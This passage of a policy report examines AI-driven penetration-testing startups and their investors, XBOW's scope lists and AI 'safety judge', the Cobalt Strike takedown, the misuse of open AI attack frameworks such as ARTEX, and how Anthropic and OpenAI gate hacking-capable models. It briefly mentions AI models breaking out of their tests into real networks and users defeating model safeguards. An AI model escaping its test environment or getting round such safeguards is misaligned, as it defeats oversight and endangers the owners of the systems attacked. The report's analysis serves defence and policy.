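| Tenzai | $75m seed, November 2025 | |
| Armadin | $189.9m, March 2026 | |
| XBOW | $120m, March 2026 | just over $1bn |
| Horizon3.ai | $250m, August 2026 | over $2bn |
| Hadrian | $40m, October 2026 | |
| Aikido | $370m, December 2026 | $4bn |

These six rounds come to about $1.04bn in little more than a year, or $675m without Aikido, whose business is broader. The total leaves out another $35m that XBOW raised in May 2026, apparently as an extension of its March round, from the corporate investors that Foley & Lardner listed. If all of that was new money, XBOW has raised about $272m. Other firms in the field include Novee, a company called A, and RunSybil, whose investors include a fund linked to Anthropic. Hadrian has raised $65m since it began (Townsend, 2026, *Hadrian Raises $40 Million to Expand Autonomous Offensive Security Platform*),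 less than Tenzai raised in its first round.

Investors give two main reasons for paying these prices. The first is a shortage of skilled people. When Sequoia Capital led XBOW's seed round, it wrote in *Partnering with XBOW* that companies were writing more code and suffering more attacks, while nearly two thirds of organisations named finding skilled testers as their biggest difficulty. The second is the speed of attacks. A yearly test made sense when attackers were few and slow, but Stanciuc notes that AI has cut the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks to hours. On this view, the startups will take work from human testers and also sell far more testing than anybody bought before, which could make a firm in a fairly specialised trade worth the billions that a large venture fund needs.

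The two investors quoted in XBOW's March announcement talked about technology, demand and corporate customers, and neither mentioned misuse. The new director from DFJ Growth, a former chief executive of the software company Sumo Logic, was to help XBOW expand among large businesses. He may well ask about safeguards in board meetings, but XBOW did not describe that as part of his job.

Frightening news also helps the sales pitch. Dina pointed out that Horizon3's round came days after AI models had broken out of their tests and into real networks. The incidents probably made the investment easier to explain, but they can hardly have caused it, since a $250m deal takes longer than a few days to negotiate.

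### Safeguards in the firms' own documents

**Proof of ownership.** Before a test, Aikido has customers prove that they control a web address by adding a record to the domain's settings or uploading a file, as its *Domain Verification* explains. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, asks for similar proof before its AI tester will attack a domain, though customers who have permission to test but cannot complete the check may bypass it. That exception has a legitimate use, because consultants often test their clients' systems.

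XBOW's *Enterprise quick start* describes no such step. The system checks that it can reach the site, log in, open several sessions at once and find at least one domain to attack. An administrator also ticks boxes to confirm that the site's firewall will admit the test and that the test account has no CAPTCHA. An outsider would struggle to arrange all this on a well-defended site, so the preparations give some indirect evidence of permission. They would not protect the small bookshop described earlier, where anyone can open an account and there may be no firewall. Customers can also choose a test that does not log in.

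According to XBOW's *Lightspeed quick start*, enterprise users join through their employer's account, and customers of the smaller version get accounts from XBOW's sales team. A salesperson might well notice an implausible buyer, but XBOW does not seem to have published what its sales staff look for, and its AWS listing offers a free trial.

**Limits on the test.** XBOW's controls over the test itself are much more detailed. A list marks each domain as open to attack, open to visits only, or blocked, and the system blocks any domain not on it. XBOW marks other companies' sites as visit-only unless the customer changes this. According to XBOW's *Run assessment*, nobody can change the list once a test has started. A second AI model, the "safety judge", reviews each command before it runs and rejects those that would destroy data, stray outside the agreed scope or send information to third parties.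 Fixed rules provide another check in case the judge makes a mistake. XBOW shuts down any agent that keeps proposing forbidden commands and pauses the test if the site stops responding.

The firms disagree about whether this is enough for a live system. XBOW tells buyers in its sales listing that they can run its product on one. Aikido's *Scope of Assessment* warns that its tests take potentially destructive actions and should be run only on copies without real customer data. XBOW also runs tests at full speed by default, although its setup guide warns that unlimited requests could overload a site and recommends starting at 250 a second.

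**Human approval.** Human testers at Cobalt, a testing company unrelated to the Cobalt Strike toolkit, review the plan and enforce the agreed limits in every job, even in its new automated service, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Cobalt launches autonomous pentest for continuous testing*. At XBOW, the customer sets the scope and starts the test, and then the safety judge does the reviewing. The customer can appoint people who may pause a test in an emergency.

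**Logs and contracts.** Customers can see every command XBOW's agents ran and the reasoning behind it, and administrators get a log of changes to the settings. These records mainly help the customer, but they would also help an investigator if XBOW or the customer handed them over. XBOW (2026) reserves the right to monitor use of its API, which lets customers' software give instructions to XBOW's, and to cut off access without notice.

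XBOW's *Terms and Conditions* require customers to obey the law and allow the company to suspend anyone who uses the service illegally. Customers must also reimburse XBOW for claims by outsiders that arise from unauthorised use. The owner of a website that a customer attacked could still try to sue XBOW, because they never signed this contract, but XBOW could recover the cost from the customer. That reduces the share of any harm the firm can expect to pay for, as long as the customer is solvent and easy to find, which a criminal using a false name would not be.

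The security startup depthfirst has a human engineer verify each flaw it finds in open-source projects and includes a suggested fix in its report to the maintainers, according to its published policy, *Our Approach to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. XBOW does not seem to have a public equivalent, although programmes on HackerOne set their own rules. It does have a policy, dated 20 November 2026, for flaws that others find in its own systems. XBOW asks them not to publish until it has confirmed a fix and at least 90 days have passed. It also asks them not to send AI-generated reports they have not validated, and it pays no bounties.

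None of these firms appears to publish how many customers it has turned away, or why. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether any firm has ever lost a sale because of a clause about illegal use.

### Known incidents

The clearest rule breach was a small one that XBOW reported itself. XBOW had used language models and some manual work to interpret the rules of HackerOne's many programmes, but one programme expelled it for running an automatic scanner, which the rules forbade. XBOW mentioned this in brackets as one of "a few hiccups" and did not say what it changed afterwards. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but XBOW's staff had pointed the system at a target whose owner had not agreed to that kind of test, which a scope check is meant to prevent.

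No public report seems to describe a customer using XBOW or one of the competitors above against a stranger's system. That is mildly reassuring. These products run on the seller's computers, where they leave records, and criminals have cheaper and more private tools. But victims may be unable to trace customer misuse, and sellers would rather not report it.

### How well the record fits the predictions

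The prediction about publicity is only partly right. XBOW announced flaws in a well-known product on the day of a funding round, but the four programs it wrote about in late 2024 were mostly obscure. Its articles from July 2025 covered both Salesforce and a WordPress plug-in called Ninja Tables. There is no sign that it published a flaw before users could get a fix.

Pressure to grow also doesn't explain why firms differ over proof of ownership. Aikido asks for it and has the highest valuation in the table. The check takes an honest customer a few minutes, so the trade-off between vetting and growth is much milder than in the earlier invented example, where vetting cut the chance of a large exit by a tenth. One successful company isn't proof that the check is harmless to sales, and most of Aikido's value may come from its other products. Still, a seller that leaves out the check can't easily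 argue that it had to for business reasons.

The record best fits the expectation that firms protect their customers more carefully than they protect strangers. XBOW uses a safety judge, fixed rules, automatic pauses and several levels of intrusiveness to stop its agents from damaging the customer's site. It relies on a contract term and the judgement of its sales staff to protect people whose sites a dishonest customer might enter as targets. Some of the controls, such as the visit-only setting for other companies' domains, protect both groups, but they depend on the customer having described the target honestly.

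There is a good argument that owner-authorised testing aligns profit with safety. An owner who buys a test has both the power and a reason to repair what it finds. The seller loses a customer if the test crashes the site, and the customer won't renew if the test raises false alarms. XBOW therefore had commercial reasons to build its validators and its safety judge without any regulator asking for them. The argument's main limit is that it depends on the buyer being the owner or having the owner's permission, which a check of a few minutes would make much more certain.

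The argument also depends on owners fixing the flaws they learn about. On HackerOne, where nobody had ordered XBOW's tests, organisations had fixed only about 12% of the reported flaws by the time XBOW published its figures, though many of the reports were recent. Paying customers presumably fix more. XBOW's product can retest old flaws to check repairs, so the company probably has much of the data needed to calculate their repair rate, but it does not appear to have published one.

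## Cobalt Strike and AI attack tools released to the public

XBOW runs its product on its own computers, so the company can cut off a customer who misuses it. A seller has much less control when its software runs on the customer's machine. Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks, has been on sale since 2012, and its history shows what a careful seller can still do once criminals have copies.

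### A vetted product and its stolen copies

Red teams, which simulate attacks on a client's network, use Cobalt Strike to see how far a real intruder could get. It places a small program on one of the client's computers, and the tester controls that program from a remote server. Raphael Mudge, an American programmer, developed it through his own company, Strategic Cyber, which seems to have funded itself through sales without raising venture capital. HelpSystems, a software company since renamed Fortra, bought Cobalt Strike in 2020. Fortra's backers were private equity firms, including HGGC and TA Associates, so it faced the pressures of a mature business with steady licence income.

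Both owners screened their buyers. A licence cost several thousand dollars a year per user, US export rules limited where it could go, and licensed copies carried a number that helped trace leaks. These measures probably kept most criminals from buying the product, but criminals downloaded pirated versions from illegal marketplaces, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. The source code also leaked, which Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) gives as one reason for the tool's lasting popularity.

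Microsoft estimated that hackers had used cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years. In 2021, attackers used one against Ireland's health service, hijacking more than 80% of its IT system and forcing the organisation of over 100,000 people offline. Microsoft also found state-backed groups from Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran using cracked copies.

### The court order and the police operation

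In March 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC to seize domains used by attackers with stolen copies of Cobalt Strike and to ask internet providers to take their servers offline. Health-ISAC is a body through which health organisations share warnings of attacks. An infected computer has to contact the attacker's server, often through a domain name, so these measures cut the attackers off from their victims.

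The case rested partly on copyright, because the criminals were running altered copies of code that Fortra owned. In *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools*, Microsoft called the operation larger and more complex than its earlier ones, which had targeted malware families. An editor noted in SANS's *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike* (2023) that criminals who share attack platforms to save money also make this kind of disruption easier.

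The police operation, called Morpheus, ended in July 2024 after a three-year investigation led by Britain's National Crime Agency. Investigators flagged 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them, or 86%. Fortra had good commercial reasons to help, because pirated copies earned it nothing and their use in ransomware attacks linked its product's name to crime.

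### Who measured the fall in abuse

In early 2025, Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years, but it gave neither the starting number nor the method of counting. Fortra also reported that it and its partners had seized over 200 domains, and that the average time from detecting a server to taking it down had dropped below a week in the United States and below two weeks worldwide.

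Outside counts also show a fall, but a later or smaller one. Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, found that Cobalt Strike accounted for about two thirds of the attack-tool servers it detected in 2024 and just over half in 2025. Much of the drop in share came from tracking more tools, and detections of Cobalt Strike itself declined only slightly. These figures include some legitimate servers. They also start in 2024, while Fortra's two-year period began in early 2023, so they would miss a large drop in 2023 and don't refute Fortra's 80% figure.

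*Botnet Threat Update* (2026), by the anti-abuse organisation Spamhaus, counts the servers that criminals use to control infected machines and shows the sharpest independently measured fall.

| Control servers found | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | 3,451 | 1,110 | −68% |
| Sliver | 1,904 | 3,008 | +58% |
| Havoc | 515 | 357 | −31% |
| All types | 21,425 | 14,952 | −30% |

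Sliver and Havoc are free, open-source tools for the same kind of test. Sliver gained 1,104 servers while Cobalt Strike lost 2,341, so new Sliver servers could have replaced fewer than half of the lost ones. The total number of servers for the three tools fell by 24%, slightly less than the drop for criminal control servers of all types.

Spamhaus does not know whether enforcement or a change in criminals' preferences caused the 68% drop. The second half of 2025 may also be a poor baseline. *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike*, by Censys, describes a sharp, brief jump in Cobalt Strike servers in December 2025, all from the networks of one recently formed organisation. If Spamhaus counted those servers, part of the drop is just the end of that surge. Still, the campaign probably reduced abuse of this one product, and some of the abuse moved to free tools whose makers have no licences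 to enforce.

### HexStrike AI and Villager

Both of these AI tools reached the public in 2025, and both work like the agents described earlier.

Security researcher Muhammad Osama published HexStrike AI on GitHub to help security testers and bug hunters. It connects a language model to more than 150 existing security programs. There is no public sign that he had outside investors. Within weeks, about 1,800 people had bookmarked the project and more than 400 had copied it. The security firm Check Point reported in September 2025 that criminals on underground forums were discussing how to use it against newly announced flaws in Citrix network equipment, and that some claimed to have succeeded. Those claims are weak evidence of actual break-ins because the people making them had something to sell.

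Villager came from Cyberspike, a name registered to a little-known company in Changchun, China. Straiker, a startup that sells protection for AI systems, reported in September 2025 that Villager had about 10,000 downloads in two months from PyPI, the public library of Python software. PyPI's figures include automatic downloads by mirror sites and security scanners, so the number of people who ran it must be lower. Cyberspike's motives and finances are obscure. One of its earlier products contained parts of AsyncRAT, a remote-control program that Spamhaus ranks second among the tools linked to criminal servers, which makes a purely defensive purpose harder to believe. Straiker warned about what Villager might become but did not document an attack that used it.

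The evidence of harm from these two tools in 2025 was forum talk and a comparison with Cobalt Strike. ARTEX soon provided much better evidence.

### ARTEX

ARTEX appeared on GitHub in July or August 2026 (accounts differ). Its developer uses the name Autumn-27, and *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) identifies him as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer. The user picks a language model from any company and sets a goal in plain language, and ARTEX divides the work among specialised agents. No report mentions an outside investor. On 8 October the developer took the code down and posted a statement that attacks ran "entirely counter to my original intent". He also wrote that he would make the tool closed-source and stop updating it, according to *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026). Cox then spoke to several people who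 were still distributing copies.

There is no reliable total of ARTEX downloads. The nearest substitute is the number of its control panels visible on the open internet. The internet-scanning service Censys found over 1,600 in early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports a later count of 8,427, based on crawl data from June to 24 November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the author withdrew the code. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, and news coverage of the withdrawal may itself have attracted users, but taking the code down did not stop its spread.

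Several investigators have documented attacks:

- The FBI's alert, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), connects ARTEX with thefts from South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.
- The same alert describes a compromise of ConnectWise, an IT management company, after which the intruders tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 of its customers' organisations. Microsoft attributes this campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls Storm-0940, which gained privileged access to some networks, as Arghire (2026), in *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks*, reports.
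- The security company CrowdStrike found a China-linked group running ARTEX with a model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek and another commercial model (CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026)). The group targeted over 200 organisations, and The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives nine as the number where investigators confirmed activity after a break-in.

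These campaigns may overlap, because security companies give the same group different names. Headlines about "hundreds" of victims can also mislead, since there were 200 targets but only nine confirmed intrusions. Other claims are less certain. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) relays a New York Times report in which officials tied ARTEX to breaches at both agencies. Many people suspected the tool when a string of outages hit American banks, airports and online services in November, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence of a link.

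Attackers also use other tools like ARTEX. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports findings from CrowdStrike and Kaspersky on campaigns that used ARTEX and the CyberStrikeAI framework. Google's threat researchers have also seen hackers use PentAGI and CAIRN.

### Why developers publish attack tools

One reason for a young security firm to give its tool away is that testers who learn it at home may ask their employers to buy the paid version. Metasploit followed this path. Rapid7, then a venture-backed company, bought the framework in 2009, kept it free and added a commercial edition, Metasploit Pro, with more automation and support. Rapid7 went public in 2015, so an open attack tool can be part of a successful venture investment.

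Publishing a tool also earns a small firm a reputation it could not afford to buy through advertising. Strangers can test the code, and good engineers who contribute improvements become easy to recruit. For investors, download figures are a sign of demand before there is any revenue. But the figures also include attackers, so a tool can look popular because criminals adopted it quickly, and its author may not know this until an incident report appears.

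Some of these benefits are available without publishing the tool. XBOW, for example, published its practice applications but kept the system that attacked them private. There is little evidence on how venture money affects the decision to publish, because none of the three AI tools above appears to have had venture backing. The open AI tool with the worst record of abuse seems to have come from one engineer, so limits on venture investors would not have stopped it.

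The author of an open-source tool has very little control over it after publication. Fortra could sue over stolen copies of Cobalt Strike because it had never permitted the copying, but an open-source licence normally gives everyone that permission in advance. Other people can delete the tool's safeguards, swap the model, or keep developing the code after its author stops. Happe and colleagues add that closing the source is only a partial remedy, since language models can now turn compiled programs back into readable code.

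The choice of model also matters because a closed model's developer can refuse suspicious requests or cancel an account. On the attackers' ARTEX installations that the FBI examined, Chinese models were the most common, and most of all low-cost DeepSeek models. The FBI attributes this partly to their price and to the lack of visible refusals when a user describes the work as a penetration test. The American laboratories' safeguards would not have applied to those users. Amazon also found groups using ARTEX to steal access keys for paid AI models, then using the stolen access for further theft.

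### The defenders' case for open tools

The best argument for building these tools is based on the cost of labour. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets and left most small organisations alone. AI agents make each attempt so cheap that attackers can profit from a low success rate across thousands of small or obscure systems that were not worth attacking before. Refusals and access limits fail once attackers can run and retrain an open-weight model themselves, so defenders need to use agents to attack their own systems first.

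A free tool makes that possible for hospitals and charities that could not pay for a test. Anyone can also read its code to see what it will do, and security companies can study it to write detection rules.

However, these arguments mostly support giving defenders such tools, and publication is only one way to do that. Zhuo and colleagues themselves want to confine attacking agents to audited test environments and pass what those agents learn to agents that can only defend. Happe and colleagues generally prefer open-weight models, for transparency and wider access, but recommend keeping models with offensive abilities closed and checking customers thoroughly. They also note that researchers can no longer defend publishing prototypes by saying they are too weak for real attacks, because a new model can improve a published tool overnight.

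The main disagreement is about whether attackers or defenders gain first. An attacker can use a new tool the same day, while a system's owner has to run it, understand the results and repair the flaws. Defenders also face rules about testing live systems that criminals ignore. On the other hand, the public record is biased towards harm, because the FBI writes an alert when hackers use ARTEX to steal data, but a company that uses it to find and fix a flaw has no reason to announce it. Nobody has a good estimate of how many flaws owners have fixed this way.

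The evidence favours holding back a tool like ARTEX. The FBI reported that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and that people with little technical skill could run several at once. Few of the organisations that most need free testing could fix anything that quickly. The case for holding back is weaker for older frameworks such as Metasploit, which need a skilled operator and which defenders have spent years learning to detect.

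### How much one firm's restraint matters

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, attributed the fall in attackers' costs largely to freely available frameworks combined with either cheap open models, which trail the best closed ones by some months, or illegally resold access to closed ones (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). It named ARTEX as the framework getting the most attention and listed five others, Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon, while noting that "different tools come and go". The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

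On this account, a single developer's decision to withhold a tool seems almost pointless. The NCSC also judged that the agents exploited no new kinds of weakness and used tools a typical attacker already had. If ARTEX had never existed, many of its users would presumably have chosen another tool from the list.

But the value of restraint depends on how much better the tool is than its substitutes, and for how long. Take some invented numbers. A firm has a tool that would let attackers break into 20 more organisations a month than the best free alternative, and would help defenders prevent five break-ins a month. An equally good free tool will appear in four months. By holding back, the firm prevents:

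(20 − 5) × 4 = 60 break-ins

If an equivalent tool already exists, the figure is zero. If the new tool helps defenders more than attackers, the figure is negative and the firm should publish. The calculation leaves out the possibility that one release speeds up the next, for instance because other developers copy its design, which would make restraint worth more.

The NCSC's account gives some evidence that attack tools are not interchangeable. Six frameworks were available but one dominated, so attackers must have found it easier to use, better or at least more famous. Attacks also began to rise within weeks of ARTEX's release. Cheaper and better models arrived in the same period, so the timing alone cannot show how much the tool contributed. The figures for Cobalt Strike and Sliver also suggest that tools are not interchangeable, because Sliver was free throughout and its growth still did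 not make up for the decline in Cobalt Strike use.

Restraint matters much more before release than after it. Autumn-27's withdrawal came about two months late, and most of the control panels appeared afterwards. Restraint also matters more when a firm's system is well ahead of any free tool than when several similar products exist. Well-funded startups with private tools are the most likely to have such a lead.

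The NCSC thinks that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. They are also noisy and so easy to detect, though the agency warns that future frameworks may be stealthier. David Chismon, one of the post's authors, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. If he is right, delaying the release of a powerful tool by a few months is worthwhile, as long as the owners of vulnerable systems use the time to fix them.

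## How AI laboratories control startups' access to hacking-capable models

Many startups that sell AI attack tools cannot decide alone how powerful a tool to release, because they rent the underlying model from an AI laboratory. The laboratory can refuse requests, reserve its strongest version for chosen customers and close accounts. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI built formal systems for doing this, which now affect what security startups can sell.

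### Startups that rent their models

XBOW, as described earlier, rents models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and switches when a better one appears. Other vendors say they need Anthropic's permission for their main line of work. Escape, which sells automated security testing, said that Anthropic's model Claude blocks building attack tools by default, and called that work "the whole platform". Ridge Security (2026) announced that Anthropic had verified it in May, which let the team behind its AI agents use Claude for exploitation work. BreachLock, a penetration-testing company, advised firms to watch Anthropic's verification process even if they don't use Claude, because it sets a precedent for stronger models. These companies evidently use Claude for some offensive work, though they may use other models too.

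A startup could avoid this dependence by training its own model, but matching the best models from scratch would cost far more than any of these firms has raised. It is cheaper to download an open-weight model and train it further on hacking tasks. The startup then controls its model, but has to start from a weaker one.

Because few laboratories make the strongest models, a rule set by one of them applies to every startup that builds on its models, including startups unknown to regulators. A founder under pressure from investors to sign up customers can drop the startup's own checks, but not those the laboratory enforces.

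### Anthropic's limits on Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Anthropic decided not to sell the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners that received it, none of them a young penetration-testing company. They include Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

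Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to its Mythos model in June, bringing the total to around 200. It declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those admitted. By then, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

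On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version that passed risky security and biology requests to an older model. Existing Mythos users received an upgrade, Mythos 5. Three days later Anthropic switched both off for every customer because the US government had ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The government feared that users could get round the models' safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported. About 100 American organisations regained Mythos 5 in late June, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

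A startup that had built its product on Fable 5 therefore lost access to the model for nearly three weeks. Firms such as XBOW, which can change models, were partly protected. European startups were in a weaker position than American ones, because the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all in the United States.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the current Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model with different safeguards. This makes the fear of jailbreaks easier to understand, because someone who defeated Fable's filters would have much of the hacking ability that Anthropic reserves for vetted customers.

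In October, Anthropic replaced its informal list with three levels of access, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. The original Mythos partners moved to the highest level.

| Level | Main work allowed | Who may apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
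| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

Every level prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

A penetration-testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams, or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered for a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent client work. For a new startup, the quickest way to qualify is probably to find a flaw in public software and be credited for it. This gives venture-backed firms a reason to disclose flaws besides impressing investors,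 though they need only one credit to qualify.

Startups face a harder condition when they want to use the model for customers. Approval covers a firm's own systems and independent bug hunting, but client work needs a separate application. Anthropic accepts applications for two kinds of client work. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and review everything the client receives. In a "constrained product", customers use a tool without directing the model or seeing its raw output, but this option is open only for the defensive work covered by the lowest access level. Firms cannot yet apply for products that let customers prompt the model.

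Automated penetration testing fits neither category well. It is Red Team work, so the constrained-product route does not cover it. XBOW also lets customers read every command its agents ran and the reasoning behind it, which is close to raw output. A firm could have its staff run each test and check the results, as Cobalt's testers do, but it would then need to hire more people as it grew, which would make it much less appealing to investors. Anthropic may have private agreements with some vendors, and all of them can still use the ordinary safeguarded models.

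The criteria also require more evidence about the tester than about the target. In-house and government teams must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems has approved each test. Anthropic does not list this confirmation among the evidence for testing firms, although the level covers only authorised work. Unless an approved firm checks, a dishonest customer could have it test a stranger's website by claiming to own the site.

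### OpenAI's verified access

OpenAI started with a programme named Trusted Access for Cyber. According to its announcement, verified users faced fewer refusals but still could not use its models to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* introduced a limited preview of a specialised model for work such as authorised penetration testing. Members of the wider programme included the security company SpecterOps and US Bank. OpenAI also gave an earlier specialised model to American and British government testers.

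Many defenders complained that the leading models refused legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August OpenAI responded with two levels of access, called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the filters around the general model, and Red adds a model trained for security research, at that time GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing a login, that each version completed:

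| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| General model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| The same model with Blue access | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, with Red access | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters made almost no difference to how often the general model answered these requests, because the model had itself learned to refuse them. A company that sells exploitation therefore needs Red access. OpenAI chose the requests used in the test, which measured willingness to answer more than skill.

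OpenAI applied the same division to its next models. It released GPT-6 Astra widely in September but withheld its strongest hacking abilities (Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026)). In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, the model that exploited 948 Linux flaws, to a select group of Red customers and promised to extend it to the rest. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a step above its predecessor (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026)).

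To approve a firm for Daybreak, OpenAI requires identity checks, account security, monitoring and a legal declaration that the work is authorised. Approved firms may not pass Daybreak to outside users or to "downstream product traffic". Vendors must apply to become partners, and OpenAI offers them either limited integrations that deliver selected outputs or managed services in which the partner's trained staff operate the model. Anthropic has nearly the same rule against extending access to customers, so a startup can't easily escape it by changing supplier.

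### What the suppliers gain

Axios pointed out that selective access let both companies earn money from dangerous abilities while keeping them from criminals, at a time when the companies were considering going public. After its free credits ran out, Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, or 68% less, so Anthropic has not used scarcity to keep the price up.

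Both companies also subsidise access. Anthropic committed up to $100m in credits for the original programme and later $35m for securing open-source software, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1bn over six months to local governments, community banks, non-profits and others. The credits help organisations that could not otherwise pay. They also cost the laboratories less than their face value and encourage recipients to build their security work around one supplier's model.

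The laboratories also compete with the startups they supply. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests fixes, and OpenAI sells a similar product, Codex Security. When Anthropic published *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* in August 2026, Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security but "coming soon" to partners' products.

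The safety argument for this arrangement was that a customer who receives only a list of flaws and patches cannot steer the model towards an attack, and that Anthropic can enforce that restriction most easily in its own software. But following this argument means the supplier's own product gets each new model first. That product overlaps most with the products of companies that scan code, such as Aikido and depthfirst, and less with XBOW's, which attacks running websites.

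Startups that use Mythos must also, by default, let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, though some customers are exempt. That data could include a startup's methods and its clients' unfixed security flaws. There is no sign that Anthropic has used the data to improve Claude Security, but a startup would still prefer not to send such material to a competitor.

Anthropic also has an interest in at least one of the startups. The Anthology Fund, which the venture firm Menlo Ventures set up with Anthropic, joined the funding round of RunSybil, a maker of AI penetration testers. Anthropic decides how much access to grant RunSybil and its rivals, while a fund linked to it would profit from RunSybil's success. There is no public evidence that RunSybil has received better treatment, but neither laboratory appears to publish its refusals or the reasons for them, so a rival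 that was refused access could not check this. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be the ideal medium-term home for large security projects of this kind. Such a body could also decide who qualifies for access.

Anthropic has other reasons to be cautious. The June shutdown, prompted by officials' doubts about its safeguards, cost it sales of its newest public model, and a serious attack through a vetted account could bring the controls back. Most startups face a much less immediate penalty when a customer misuses their product.

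### A model of who withholding delays

Holding a model back helps only if it slows attackers more than defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines four options for a laboratory that could release its model as open-weight: keeping control permanently, giving the model to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, or publishing it with almost none.

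Commey separates skilled attackers, such as state agencies, from opportunists who use whatever is easy to get. Skilled attackers and ordinary defenders can both find a substitute for a withheld model, for instance by stealing it, buying access through an intermediary or using a foreign release. Each group has a constant rate of success, λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years. In the main example skilled attackers wait 1.05 years and defenders 1.43. If publication gives a group an ability of value q, the expected gain after t years, compared with withholding, is

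q × e^(−λt)

The exponential term is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. With q set to 1 and t to one year, publication adds 0.50 for defenders, 0.39 for skilled attackers and nearly 1 for opportunists, who have almost no other route. This is the main reason a finding about skilled attackers does not settle the matter. The ARTEX attacks involved people with little technical skill as well as state-backed groups.

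Commey's model then adds up the benefits to everyone, the harm, and a one-off loss from publication because nobody can recall published files. In the main example, the best option is giving defenders the AI model for 1.72 years and then publishing it, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. Permanent control is third. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publication with safeguards came out best in 44%, early access for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18% and publication with few safeguards in 7%. The inputs are illustrative and the shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so the shares are not probabilities. With wider ranges, permanent control's share rises to 32%.

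A private laboratory would choose differently. Commey writes its payoff as

profit − χ × harm

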